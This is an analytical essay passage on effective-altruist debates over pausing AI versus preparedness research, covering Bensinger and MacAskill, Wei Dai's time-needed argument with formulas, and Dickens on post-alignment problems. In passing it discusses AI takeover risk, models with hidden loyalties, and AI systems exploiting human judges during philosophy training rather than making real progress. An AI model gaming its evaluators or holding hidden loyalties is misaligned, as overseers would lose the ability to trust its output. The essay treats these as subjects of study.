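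If he is right, a demand for a halt cost the field a very large sum. But the evidence is one conversation with an unnamed person, and the link to the article is a guess. The same article may have drawn other donors' attention to AI, and nobody has counted those donors. MacAskill was in the room and doesn't favour a ban, so it is odd that he couldn't clear up the confusion. A donor who dislikes the idea of a ban that strongly might have found other reasons to refuse.

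The opposite effect is no better documented. Mowshowitz argues that many great social changes came from people who demanded what most politicians considered unthinkable. He cites the abolition of slavery and, among harmful changes, the imposition of communism and fascism. These demands all succeeded, and a fair test would also have to include extreme demands that failed.

The charge came up again in 2026, when a critic told Bensinger that MIRI and some people around PauseAI were trying to sabotage every strategy except their own. Bensinger asked how they were supposedly doing this. He doubted that a leading researcher at Anthropic would become depressed and abandon interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because MIRI's staff criticised the company. He also pointed out that Amodei had publicly dismissed the idea of a US-China agreement not to build superintelligence,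 which could itself make an agreement less likely. Bensinger's question is fair to ask of anyone who makes a diversion objection, including pause advocates. A campaign could more plausibly drive off a donor than stop a researcher from working.

### Why MacAskill leans towards speeding up

Bensinger had also accused MacAskill of wanting to race to superintelligence as fast as possible. MacAskill denied it but admitted to "a grain of truth". He said he was fairly agnostic about whether faster or slower AI development would be better at present, often changed his mind, and leaned towards thinking that a speed-up would be mildly good.

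An earlier start would stretch out the intelligence explosion, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had argued, and there would be fewer chips for it to run on. Society would also recognize the danger earlier and have longer to invest in aligning more powerful systems. The paper presented an early start as one of several possible routes, but here it is a judgment about the present.

MacAskill illustrated the idea with two alternative histories. In the first, scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, discovered algorithms as efficient as the human brain. Progress would then have depended on building computers, which is slower than improving software and easier to control. In the second, the world had been spending a tenth of its economy on AI for decades, so computing power was no longer growing quickly and only better algorithms would push AI forward.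 One critic answered that the Dartmouth discovery would have set off a slow but unstoppable explosion before anyone had thought about alignment.

Both imagined worlds used up one source of fast growth before the dangerous period. A speed-up today wouldn't clearly do that, because much of the money that speeds up AI now buys chips, and any chips still in service when the intelligence explosion starts would help it go further. Leaning toward a speed-up also fits badly with Forethought's own agenda of slow work on treaties and institutions. Each year sooner that AGI arrives leaves one year less for that work, unless people take AI seriously enough to make up for the lost time.

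His forecast helps explain this lean. MacAskill expects fully automated AI research to produce three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He gives a 10 to 20% chance to much larger explosions, and suspects that this accounts for much of the difference between his optimism and that of more worried colleagues. In general, he thinks that how an intelligence explosion happens and how people govern it matter much more than when it happens. Another critic replied that nobody is currently governing it.

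### What the two sides turned out to share

Before MacAskill answered, Bensinger had discussed the review with Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Mowshowitz, Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third.

Shlegeris called Bensinger's account of MacAskill's views a ridiculous straw man. As Shlegeris understood him, MacAskill put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 5% and considered that far too high. He also thought that the AI companies were reckless and incompetent about the risk, and that rushing through superintelligence was extremely dangerous.

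If that was right, Bensinger said, MacAskill agreed with most of what MIRI cares about: a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, and the world might want one at some point; the companies were wildly irresponsible; governments should get very involved and monitor computing power extensively; and AI systems with goals of their own were a serious part of the danger, alongside misuse by people. Bensinger cared far more about these points than about whether the risk was 20 to 50% or close to certain. Shlegeris agreed that these points mattered most for decisions.

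The overlap proved real but narrower than that. In his later answer, MacAskill confirmed that he supported monitoring, valued being able to slow down and thought the situation was crazy. He also leaned towards speeding up, a view no one at MIRI shares, and put the risk well below 20%. He never said that a halt would be good in principle.

Readers of the review were unlikely to see even this much agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares's book centers on the claim that superintelligence developed on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone. MacAskill responded to that claim, which Shlegeris thought was perfectly reasonable, but it meant that the points the two sides agreed on never came up. Bensinger wished both sides would stress those points more, especially in front of a hundred thousand people on X who didn't know MacAskill's other work.

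MacAskill did write that the risk of takeover was "enormously important". When Shlegeris asked Bensinger about this, Bensinger said he had taken it for politeness. He remembered that MacAskill had once seemed unworried about near-term catastrophes, so he thought the phrase might refer to a one-in-10,000 risk. He added that it might be an Oxford philosopher's way of saying that humanity was playing Russian roulette.

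Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, misread the book in turn when he defended MacAskill. He said MacAskill must have been objecting to crude tools such as banning anyone from owning more than eight AI chips. Another participant pointed out that in the book, eight chips is a possible threshold for monitoring, and owning more would be legal.

Tone made the dispute worse. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that each camp thinks its own tone is more persuasive. People who favour gradual measures speak moderately to keep the trust of universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases. To readers used to MIRI's bluntness, moderate language can easily sound like a lack of concern.

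### Whether silence on slowing down means acceptance

MacAskill's silence was poor evidence of what he believed. Bensinger wrongly inferred from one paragraph and several omissions that MacAskill opposed monitoring, trusted the builders of superintelligence and wanted governments to stand aside. MacAskill and Moorhouse had published ways of slowing the intelligence explosion six months earlier. Bensinger later said that he should have asked MacAskill which of several awkward positions he held, instead of arguing against his own best guess. Critics who read acceptance of AGI into a preparedness paper could likewise ask the writers what they believe.

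But Bensinger had relied on more than silence. MacAskill had rejected a sentence saying that companies should not be allowed to charge ahead, and had offered in its place only unspecified "agendas" and a hint about narrower bans. Habryka, who thought Bensinger had misread the review, agreed that MacAskill's sentence, taken literally, was wrong and implied a rather crazy view of the world. Most preparedness papers don't mention a ban at all, which is weaker evidence of what their authors think than a rejection like MacAskill's.

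Shlegeris asked AI models whether Bensinger's summary was fair to the review, and reported that they found it inaccurate. This shows that the summary went beyond the text, but not what an ordinary reader would have learned from the review. Bensinger still expected most readers to interpret it as he had. Nobody tested that, although it would have been simple to show the review to a few hundred people who had never heard of MacAskill and ask them whether he would support a law to slow AI down.

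Bensinger later proposed a stricter standard for judging what companies tell the public. In his 2026 criticism of Anthropic, he argued that a company should be judged by its average statement, weighted by how visible it tries to make each one, so it isn't enough for its leaders to have said something alarming somewhere. An independent philosopher has less of a duty to warn than a company building the technology, but the preparedness literature still does poorly by this standard. Forethought's main paper contains little about slowing down, and MacAskill's review left the subject out. A reader who has seen only the prominent parts could reasonably but wrongly conclude that these writers don't consider slowing down a serious option.

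Shlegeris had remarked to Bensinger that an option to slow AI development in future would be extremely valuable. Bensinger said he would have felt dramatically more positive about the review if it had included that one sentence, which MacAskill later adopted word for word. Stating his views in full would have been harder for MacAskill, because he would also have had to tell the same readers that, for the moment, he leaned towards going faster.

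## Wei Dai and MacAskill on how much time the problems need

A day after MacAskill published his advice to effective altruists in October 2025, Wei Dai replied that some of the problems on his list may take decades to solve, and that nobody will have that long unless AI development stops. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, and he has long written about AI safety, according to the notes to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Moorhouse's interview with him. He doesn't dispute that the problems matter, but he worries that a movement set up to solve them could make a pause harder to get.

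### Why some of the problems could take decades

In a comment under MacAskill's post, Dai names three risks that would remain even if no AI system tried to take over. One is AI welfare. A company running a million copies of an AI system might want to know whether switching them off overnight would harm anyone. The answer may depend on understanding consciousness, which Dai calls a notoriously hard philosophical problem. Watching the copies more closely wouldn't settle the question, because people disagree about what would make any system conscious.

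Another is persuasion and manipulation by AI. Dai thinks that defending against it may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. Judging by comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, he expects this to take at least several decades. He doesn't spell out the connection, but it is probably that telling manipulation from teaching can require knowing what a good argument about values looks like. A fact-checker can catch an AI system that lies about a vaccine. But if a system leads somebody through a series of plausible steps to the conclusion that their family has no special claim on them, there may be no false fact to catch.

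The third risk is concentration of power. Dai suspects that the nature of AGI, or of the economy after it, may favour concentration so strongly that no good solution exists. This risk is a weaker reason for a pause than the other two. More years of thinking might explain consciousness, but if the economics of AGI favours a few owners, a pause would only postpone the problem. Someone replying to Dai on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people who act on your behalf to act in your interest. People have worked on that for centuries, so there is no particular reason to expect a few more decades to be enough.

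Dai claims only that people will probably fail to solve "one or more" of these problems without a long pause. That could be true even if each problem, taken alone, would probably be solved. If each of the three had an independent 70% chance of a good enough solution in time, the chance of solving all three would be about 34%.

Others had already doubted that there would be enough time for alignment. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that even decades might not be enough to prepare for the most dangerous AI, because nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come in such a young science. Dai extends this doubt to problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded.

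### How a movement could get in the way of a pause

In the rest of the comment, Dai describes how preparedness could divert support from a pause. People might create a movement around these problems, or redirect an existing one, without saying early on that the problems may be unsolvable in the time available. Because people tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, the movement would then produce "a group of people whose identities, livelihoods, and social status are tied up" with having good solutions, or solutions they think are good. Dai expects this to make it harder to build agreement later that pausing is desirable.

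Suppose a minister considering a pause asks the country's leading expert on AI welfare whether society could cope with machines that may be conscious. The expert runs a twenty-person institute and has published a framework that three companies use. She can honestly say that the framework is promising. But to recommend a pause, she would have to say that it isn't good enough, and perhaps that nothing her institute could produce within ten years would be.

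This could happen even if the movement took no money or staff from pause campaigns, everyone in it had favoured a pause when they joined, and nobody was dishonest. That makes it hard to test, and the evidence for it consists of comparisons with other movements.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, Dai compares it with the early years of AI safety. He thinks people in the field made a clear mistake by not stressing that it might be impossible to solve alignment in time without a long pause. Some have since changed their minds about pausing, but they haven't publicly acknowledged the mistake, so he holds them partly responsible if others repeat it.

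Dai also offers his own behaviour as an example. Yudkowsky's original plan was to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and his circle treated decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, as the most important open philosophical problem in the field. Dai says he argued against the race from the beginning, but perhaps not hard enough, because he had "personally benefitted" from these ideas. He was already interested in decision theory and had found a community that took his work seriously. This is one person's recollection, but it is direct evidence that status can soften a critic, and Dai could easily have left it out.

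MIRI is a counterexample from the same history. Few organisations had tied their identity more closely to solving alignment, yet its leaders now campaign for a halt. Dai credits Yudkowsky with trying hard to undo the idea of a race. Experts can therefore abandon the hope they built their careers on, though MIRI took many years to do so, and its earlier message may have outlasted its change of mind. Another person who replied to Dai thought some AI company leaders probably still had in mind the idea of racing to build a friendly AI.

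MacAskill accepts that movements can harden in this way. He told another commenter that social movements lose much of their potential impact by getting stuck on a fixed set of ideas. His examples were environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, animal advocates who focus on veganism and workers' advocates who oppose capitalism. He expects the same forces to act on effective altruism, and recommends his new causes partly to resist them. He didn't say what would stop people from getting stuck on the new causes too.

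MacAskill's essay's general answer is a culture in which people change their minds quickly. Dai doubts that anyone can create such a culture at will. He thinks his own self-scepticism came mostly from early work in cryptography, where others soon found clear flaws in schemes he had believed secure, until he stopped trusting his first impressions. Nobody can refute a theory of AI welfare that quickly. Another commenter, "cb", thought the shortage of feedback in these fields made it much easier to do no good, or to do harm by shaping their early direction badly, and did not want most newcomers to enter them yet.

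Dai was also wary of making effective altruism the hub for this work, because he regards its strong commitment to impartial altruism as a sign of philosophical overconfidence. He exempted MacAskill, who has often discussed his own uncertainty. MacAskill replied that the movement shouldn't be the only hub, but almost nobody else was working on these problems. He asked whether it had been bad that almost all the early work on alignment came from effective altruists and their close allies. Dai had partly answered this on LessWrong, where he complained that the early alignment researchers didn't warn people that they might run out of time.

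Bensinger's advice to state conditions openly would help here too. If a movement warned from the start that it might need a pause, the experts who joined it would lose less face by saying later that time had run out. MacAskill's essay contains no such warning. His reply to Dai quoted only Dai's first sentence and argued about how much time the problems need, without discussing the danger that a movement could become an obstacle.

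### MacAskill's case that the first months matter most

MacAskill objected to Dai's talk of solving the problems or reducing them to an acceptable level. He thinks people should instead ask how much good they can expect to do. For example, a hospital can justify a new ward by the patients it will treat, even though the ward won't end disease.

He then said he favoured slowing the intelligence explosion, and in particular pausing at human level. This is consistent with his admission that he leaned towards faster development for now, since the delay he wants would come later. But he disputed the need for decades. His argument is about how long a software-only intelligence explosion would last, and how much better things would go if it lasted longer.

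MacAskill proposed that the value of a longer intelligence explosion rises at least as steeply as a logarithm at the start, and flattens at least as much afterwards. A logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling, so extending the explosion from six months to a year would be worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty. Each month of the shorter extension would be worth 20 times as much, and MacAskill thinks it would be far easier to achieve. He suspects that the true curve flattens even faster, which would make the early months more valuable still.

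He gave several reasons. Work on most problems, especially research problems, has diminishing returns, and nobody can do better than solve a problem completely. He also sees particular gains from short delays, which would keep people from being taken by surprise and help them reach viatopia. He uses that name in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* for his positive vision of society after superintelligence.

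The ceiling shows less than he wants, because it means only that the curve must flatten eventually. A curve can start slowly, climb steeply and then flatten, as the share of a population that has caught a new infection does. The first stretch of such a curve is the least valuable part, despite the ceiling.

His remark that nobody knows how hard these problems are supports him better, although he didn't develop it. Suppose we have no idea whether a problem will take a month or a century, and think it equally likely to be solved in each doubling of time between the two. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the chance rises logarithmically with time.

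### What changes when several problems must all be solved

A week after MacAskill's reply, Dai answered that his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but that he and MacAskill might be picturing it differently. He gave three reasons why extra time might become more valuable as a pause goes on (a convex curve) rather than less valuable (a concave one).

His main reason is that a near-optimal future may require people to solve every one of several problems. If a boat has four holes, mending one doesn't keep it afloat, and the last repair is worth more than the first. Dai illustrated this with a formula,

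*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

where *x* is the length of the pause in years and *f* is the chance of solving one problem. With no pause, the chance is a half. Each further decade halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving all of them is *f* multiplied by itself four times, or *f*^4.

| Years of pause | One problem | Four problems, all needed | Eight problems, all needed |
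| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

For a single problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. For four problems, the first decade adds 25 points and the second adds 27. For eight, the first adds about 10 points, and the second and third add about 25 each.

A little calculus shows how long this lasts. Let *N* be the number of problems, and let *u* = 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) be the chance that a given problem is still unsolved after *x* years. The chance of complete success is (1 − *u*)^*N*. Its second derivative with respect to *x*, which is positive when the curve is convex, equals a positive constant times

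*u* (1 − *u*)^(*N* − 2) (*Nu* − 1)

The sign therefore depends on whether *Nu* is greater than 1. That is the case as long as 2^(1 + *x*/10) is less than *N*, or in other words until

*x* = 10 (log₂ *N* − 1)

This gives 10 years for four problems, 20 for eight and 30 for 16. With one or two problems, the curve is never convex. *Nu* is also the average number of problems still unsolved after *x* years, so extra time keeps getting more valuable as long as people should expect more than one problem to remain unsolved.

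Dai offered the formula as an illustration, and it depends on two assumptions that he didn't defend. One is that the problems are solved independently. If they tend to be solved together, perhaps because a single advance in metaphilosophy would help with all of them, the four-problem curve looks more like the curve for one problem. The other is that the future loses most of its value unless people solve every problem. If solving one of four problems secured a quarter of the value, the average outcome would follow *f*, and MacAskill would be right that extra time brings diminishing returns.

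MacAskill had already partly accepted that success on one problem multiplies the value of success on another. Under his post, the philosopher Toby Ord had described two hurdles, a 90% chance of falling to misaligned AI and a 90% chance that the survivors then waste most of the future's value. Together they leave only 1% of the hoped-for value. Removing one risk entirely raises this to 10%, and halving both raises it to just over 30%. MacAskill agreed, and gave an example in which the risk of takeover was 90% and other problems would halve the remaining value. Removing the risk of takeover would raise the expected value from 5% to 50%. Halving both losses would raise it to 41%, and he thought this would probably be easier.

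Both used this arithmetic to argue for working on several problems at once. It also supports a pause, because extra time helps with every problem limited by time.

### How long each problem takes

Whether the curve is convex or concave matters less than Dai's ten-year figure. Even for a single problem, where his curve is concave, going from six months to a year adds only 1.6 percentage points, while going from ten years to twenty adds 12.5. MacAskill's rule that each doubling is worth at least as much as the next one fails on that curve too, because the formula assumes that a problem takes about a decade to solve, so a few months can't make much difference.

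MacAskill's own curve also changes if there are several problems and all of them must be solved. Suppose there are four independent problems, each equally likely to be solved in any doubling of time between one month and 100 years. The chance of solving all four is then 0.4% within six months, 1.5% within a year, 21% within ten years and 36% within twenty. Going from six months to a year adds about one percentage point, while going from ten years to twenty adds 15. But each month in the earlier step adds about one and a half times as much as each month in the later one, so somebody who can win only a short delay would still have good reason to try.

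MacAskill and Dai are also counting different kinds of time. MacAskill's months fall within an intelligence explosion, when enormous numbers of AI systems are doing research. Dai's *x* is years of pause or slowdown, during which humans would do most of the thinking. If AI systems could do a decade's worth of this work every six months, MacAskill's step from six months to a year would equal Dai's step from ten years to twenty, and the chance of solving all four problems would rise from 32% to 59%. If they couldn't do this work, the extra six months would add only six months of human philosophy, and the chance would rise by about one percentage point.

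Dai's two other reasons for convexity concern what humans might become able to do during a long pause. One is that technologies for enhancing human intelligence might arrive, and each cohort of enhanced people could speed up the work as it matured. If the first cohort needed twenty years to grow up, a five-year pause would not benefit from it. A contributor to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, doubted that greater intelligence would lead to better decisions about AI, because in their experience it isn't closely correlated with good judgment about AI risk. The contributor also thought there would be too few geniuses to change how executives and other decision-makers behave.

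The other reason is that there may be a threshold at which humanity understands enough, or coordinates well enough, to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, such as agreeing not to continue until the risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that threshold would be extremely valuable, and a pause that ended just short of it would miss most of the benefit. This is true if people know roughly where the threshold is. If it could be anywhere, humanity might cross it in any given month, and the expected value of a pause rises much more smoothly with its length.

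Dai was right that his warning about a movement doesn't depend on any of this. If members of the movement resist a pause because their careers rest on having solutions, they will resist a six-month pause as well as a thirty-year one. The curve only affects how much the world would lose. MacAskill thinks even a short delay is very valuable, so he has as much reason as Dai to worry about anything that might prevent one.

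### Whether AI can do the work sooner

MacAskill thinks people can make progress on these problems without slowing AI development. Developers could do the tedious work of training AI systems on them, so that the systems become useful months earlier. For those problems, getting that help three months earlier has much the same effect as a three-month delay. He also wants arrangements that ensure people use AI to work on the problems, and leaders who care about the results and listen to them. He would take the easiest steps against the worst outcomes too, such as an agreement that AI systems must follow the law, checks for hidden loyalties in models, and some protection against AI advisers that only reinforce their users' politics.

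Dai answered that the training could backfire badly. Progress in philosophy can be measured only by human judgment, and an AI system may find it easier to exploit that judgment than to make real progress. He said that researchers who use language models to grade other models during training apparently run into this problem constantly. A chemist can test whether a proposed drug works, but someone reading a proposed theory of consciousness can only ask whether it seems convincing, which is what the training would have rewarded. Dai also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't, or shouldn't, trust the results.

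Forethought has since published material on both sides of this question. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post, Bentham's Bulldog agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge, but is still fairly optimistic about getting good philosophy from AI. In a podcast on handing moral reasoning over to AI, Forethought discussed whether people could recognise an AI system that was better at philosophy than any human. Moorhouse was sceptical that having AI systems repeatedly evaluate their own reasoning would work well enough.

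Dai's objection doesn't affect all of MacAskill's measures. Auditors can check whether an AI is secretly loyal to a general without a theory of philosophical reasoning, and requiring AI systems to obey the law takes lawyers and engineers more than philosophers. Dai didn't comment on those proposals, which mostly address coups and concentrated power. His doubts about checking AI's work apply mainly to welfare and persuasion.

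Some people who replied to Dai on LessWrong thought that a pause wouldn't help either. One argued that questions of value have no correct answer, so more time wouldn't produce one. Another thought agreement on a pause was impossible whatever people had invested in their solutions, and that governments would manage a "tiny 'speed bump'" at most, too short to help with any of these risks. If so, the movement Dai fears would do no harm, because it would have no pause to prevent. But this commenter's certainty is hard to justify, and a small chance of a pause could still be worth protecting.

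A third went much further than Dai, and wanted a ban on AGI for at least a very long time. They suspected that there would never be a right time to build AI more capable than humanity. On that view, it is a mistake to ask how much time the problems need, because the question implies that AGI becomes acceptable once people have solved them.

### Katz's question

Tristan Katz noticed that MacAskill had said he favoured slowing down, but that his essay was about making AI go well. He commented on MacAskill's post that most effective altruists see a significant chance that AGI will go very badly, and that many consider doom the default outcome. If so, he asked, isn't pausing or slowing down the best thing to do "no matter what"? He also asked why MacAskill was optimistic about making AGI go well but pessimistic about delaying it for long enough.

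"No matter what" is too strong, because a greater danger makes smaller measures more valuable as well as a pause. Katz's other question is harder to dismiss. Like winning a pause, it is a political task to persuade an AI company to let outsiders inspect its models for hidden loyalties, or to persuade leaders to listen to what AI systems conclude about consciousness. MacAskill's essay doesn't explain why these tasks would be so much easier than winning a pause.

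MacAskill's curve also makes the question more pressing. If extending the time available from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve, then campaigning for the short slowdown looks like one of the best uses of anybody's time. MacAskill could object that a decades-long pause is out of reach, but he can't say that about a goal he himself calls easier. His essay still doesn't include the short slowdown among the causes it names.

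### Aldred's three positions and Dai's plan B

In December 2025 Will Aldred, who was considering starting a grantmaking programme on metaphilosophy, described three positions and asked MacAskill which he held.

In one, MacAskill would agree with Dai that relying on AI systems to answer these questions carries a real chance of moral catastrophe, because even aligned systems could unintentionally corrupt human values. He would think that a sane world would pause for decades but that ours won't, so the best available plan is to make AI systems better at philosophy relative to their other abilities. In another, he wouldn't believe in that danger. He would be fairly confident that what is good depends on what people would want after ideal reflection, and would expect a near-best future if everyone got a share of the universe and could trade. In the last, he would hand moral questions over to AI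 entirely. He would reason that if AI systems can match the best human philosophers on today's problems, we have no more reason to distrust their answers to new problems than humans' answers, and that the humans who would be in charge fall far short of the best philosophers.

None of these quite fits what MacAskill had told Dai, that a fairly short delay when AI is near human level would bring much of the benefit. But his answer leaves Aldred's main question open, because someone would still have to decide during those extra months whether to believe the AI systems' conclusions.

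Aldred asked Dai for a plan B: how he would spend $1 billion on AI labour at the most critical time if nobody paused AI. Dai said it would depend on what the systems were like, but that he had recently concluded that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice from AI might be worth more than good philosophy. He meant strategy at the highest level, which he expects AI companies to neglect in favour of the kind that helps with concrete tasks. He would begin by asking the system what he ought to be asking it, and what else he should do with the money. He would then need to get leaders and the public to trust the answers, and he suggested that a strategically competent AI could help with that too.

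This answer is surprisingly hopeful, given what he had said about trust two months earlier. He acknowledged that the usual difficulties of verifying AI's answers applied. He also worried that AI systems might tell different people different things, and asked what philosophical answers Elon Musk would get from Grok, his own company's chatbot.

While writing it, Dai noticed that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science and technology, because they seemingly don't have to wait for experiments, as science and technology often do. This helps MacAskill's side, since the months of an intelligence explosion could then contain a great deal of philosophical progress, and the decades in Dai's formula would shrink. Dai wrote that he wasn't sure what this implied. His other difficulty would remain, because if AI produced a century's worth of philosophy in a month, readers would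 still have to check it.

By October 2026, MacAskill had not replied in the thread to Katz, Aldred or Dai's second round of arguments. Nor had he replied to Michael Dickens, who asked in April 2026 why achieving the pause at human level that MacAskill says he favours shouldn't be a top priority. These comments came late in a long discussion, and he may not have returned to it. Forethought discussed some of the same matters in its interview with Dai, whose topics included metaphilosophy, persuasion by AI, and how status games distort important decisions about AI. That last topic is close to his warning about a movement with too much invested in its own solutions.

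## Michael Dickens on pausing as the answer to the same problems

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism and AI on his own website and on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that anyone who takes the preparedness agenda seriously should want a pause. He made this argument months before he asked MacAskill why a pause at human level shouldn't be a top priority. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) accepted that the problems MacAskill wants people to prepare for are real, but doubted that research will solve them in time.

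Post-alignment problems are the serious problems that would remain if AI systems reliably did what people meant them to do. Dickens's examples include misuse, AI welfare, the interests of animals, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, conflicts that cause suffering on an enormous scale, and moral error, meaning that people might build the future on mistaken values. Most of these problems also concern Forethought. The list leaves out takeover, so somebody who expects alignment to go well can still accept Dickens's argument. His argument hardly depends on the chance of takeover, whereas the calculation of what preparation is worth depended mostly on it.

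### Why he expects research to fail

Dickens assumes that AI transforms the world within ten years. He says researchers on these problems can't tell how much progress they are making or how much work remains, and that there has been "depressingly little progress in 300 years" on similar philosophical problems. Like Dai, he thinks getting just one of several problems wrong could be catastrophic, and he says most lines of research address only one. He thinks people might get lucky and solve one major problem in time, but are extremely unlikely to solve them all.

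Dickens also says that people who write research agendas shouldn't assume research is the right response. If they believe it is, he says, they should argue for it and explain what they would do if there were only a few years left.

Dickens's comparison with philosophy suits AI welfare and moral error better than the other problems on his list. Governments have long dealt with unemployment, and they can restrict who may order dangerous DNA without settling any question in ethics. He also argues only against research, and much of what advocates of preparedness propose isn't research. Forethought puts an independent evaluator of AI character first among its suggested projects, and a treaty to share power would need diplomats more than philosophers. Someone could accept everything he says about research and still conclude that people should build institutions, an option he doesn't discuss.

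### The four approaches he compares

Dickens considers four alternatives to studying the problems one at a time. He spends the least time on meta-research, which asks what approach would help with all the problems at once. His own essay is an example of meta-research. He thinks this work quickly loses its value, because people eventually have to choose a strategy and follow it.

Dickens prefers to pause frontier AI development until people know how to solve the problems. He accepts the usual objections that a global pause is hard to achieve and a partial one may be worse than none, but he thinks post-alignment problems strengthen the case for a pause in one way. AI companies care about alignment and are working on it, so an optimist can hope they will succeed without a pause. But they aren't working on post-alignment problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on some of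 them.

Another plan is to pause AI at human level and use it to solve these problems as well as alignment. Dickens points out that the pause would have to come before an intelligence explosion, and that the human-level systems would already have to be aligned well enough and impossible to trick into helping criminals. People could instead try to solve everything without a pause, after AI greatly increases productivity but before it controls the future. He thinks this would work only if the problems are much easier than they look. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default the intelligence explosion would happen before the philosophical problems were solved.

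The remaining approach is to build superintelligence but steer it towards solving the problems. Dickens says most of the problems stem from mistakes in ethics or philosophy, which a clever enough AI might correct. But he doubts that developers could train an AI to do so. Experts can tell that Kant's philosophy is better than an undergraduate's, but he asks whether they can tell if it is better than Hume's, and solving the problems would take better philosophy than either produced. As far as he knows, nobody works on this full-time, and even if someone did, the companies would have to adopt their methods.

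He adds that knowing what is right doesn't lead people to do it. Almost all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. A superintelligence would therefore have to do the ethical thing even when people wanted something else, but many people would consider an AI that overruled them misaligned.

### Whether anyone would use the time

Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable or that it would help, and recommends it only because he has stronger doubts about the alternatives. His main worry is that people mostly don't care about problems such as AI welfare and wild animal suffering, so a pause could end without anyone having made progress on them. He suggests that an aligned superintelligence might handle these problems better than humans would, even if nobody directed it to them.

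The worry is less serious for some of his problems than for others. Voters care about their jobs, and they would press a government that had paused AI to use the time to protect those jobs. Few voters would ask for research into whether AI systems can suffer unless somebody had persuaded them that it mattered. So for the neglected problems, a pause would probably achieve more if a small group was already working on them when it began. That is a reason to support some preparedness research now, even if nobody expects it to be finished before AGI arrives. Dickens doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from his doubt and is a form of the complement reply.

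### Replies from a sceptic and a sympathetic researcher

In a comment on the essay, "calebp" asked why human-level AI wouldn't solve the problems, since it should be able to solve any problem that humans can. The commenter accepted that AI may be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easier to evaluate, but said that very powerful systems would almost by definition be better at it than people are now. That doesn't answer Dickens's point about the order of events. AI may surpass every human at AI research a year before it does so at philosophy, in which case the intelligence explosion starts first. The commenter had a stronger argument that a pause at human level would reduce the risk of misalignment, because people would have much better evidence that they could control human-level systems than superintelligent ones.

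Another commenter, "Tax Geek", researches how AI could increase inequality and concentrate power. Tax Geek agreed with most of the essay and wants a global pause, but had "no idea" what they personally could do to help achieve one, while they had some idea of what to do about inequality.

This is a defence of preparedness work based on comparative advantage, the principle that a group achieves most when each member does the work for which they give up least. Suppose an economist can write four papers a year or recruit 20 volunteers for a pause campaign, while an organiser can write one paper or recruit 100 volunteers. If both split their time equally between the two tasks, they produce two and a half papers and 60 volunteers. If each sticks to their stronger skill, they produce four papers and 100 volunteers. The campaign therefore gains nothing by persuading the economist to spend half the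 year recruiting if the organiser then has to spend half the year writing.

The principle doesn't determine how many people should do each job, though. If the economist also became an organiser, the pair would produce 120 volunteers and no papers, instead of 100 volunteers and four papers. That would be better if a paper is worth less than five volunteers. Dickens thinks most such papers are worth very little because the problems won't be solved in time, so the argument from comparative advantage won't persuade him until somebody shows that the research is useful.

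The point also applies less to people who haven't specialised yet. MacAskill's advice is partly for students, who have no papers to give up. Researchers who are bad at campaigning can still give money to people who are good at it. Tax Geek's uncertainty may only show that the campaigns haven't explained what an economist could do for them. But if many preparedness researchers are in the same position, the campaigns are losing few useful staff to preparedness, though one commenter's case doesn't show how common this is.

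### The pause that MacAskill says he favours

In his essay, Dickens said that people who plan to pause at human level should treat laying the groundwork for a pause as the best thing to do today. In April 2026, he applied this argument in a question to MacAskill, who had publicly endorsed such a pause.

MacAskill had sketched some of the groundwork two months earlier. *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposed that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts declares that an intelligence explosion has begun. During that month, the US would hold a convention to draft treaties on issues including new weapons, digital beings, space and further AI development. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had suggested a similar trigger, but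 without the pause.

MacAskill expects the leading country to be more than a month ahead, so it could pause for a month without losing its lead. He thinks politicians would see the danger more easily by then and that AI could help delegates deliberate. If they needed more time, they could extend the convention. He admits that the plan might fail if the lead were only a few months or the takeoff were very fast.

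He published the proposal as a note from a line of research he didn't plan to pursue, which makes Dickens's question harder to avoid. He considered the objection that planning is pointless because politicians will either see the explosion coming and act anyway, or miss it and ignore the trigger. He replied that people can significantly increase the chance that leaders see it coming and respond well. If he is right, that is a reason to prioritize this work, though he could still say that others are better placed to do it than a philosopher.

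### Why a later pause could be harder

In July 2026, Dickens argued in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting until AI reaches human level would make a pause more difficult. He counts AI as human-level when it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. AI like that would be so valuable, he argued, that industry lobbyists would resist a pause much harder than they would now.

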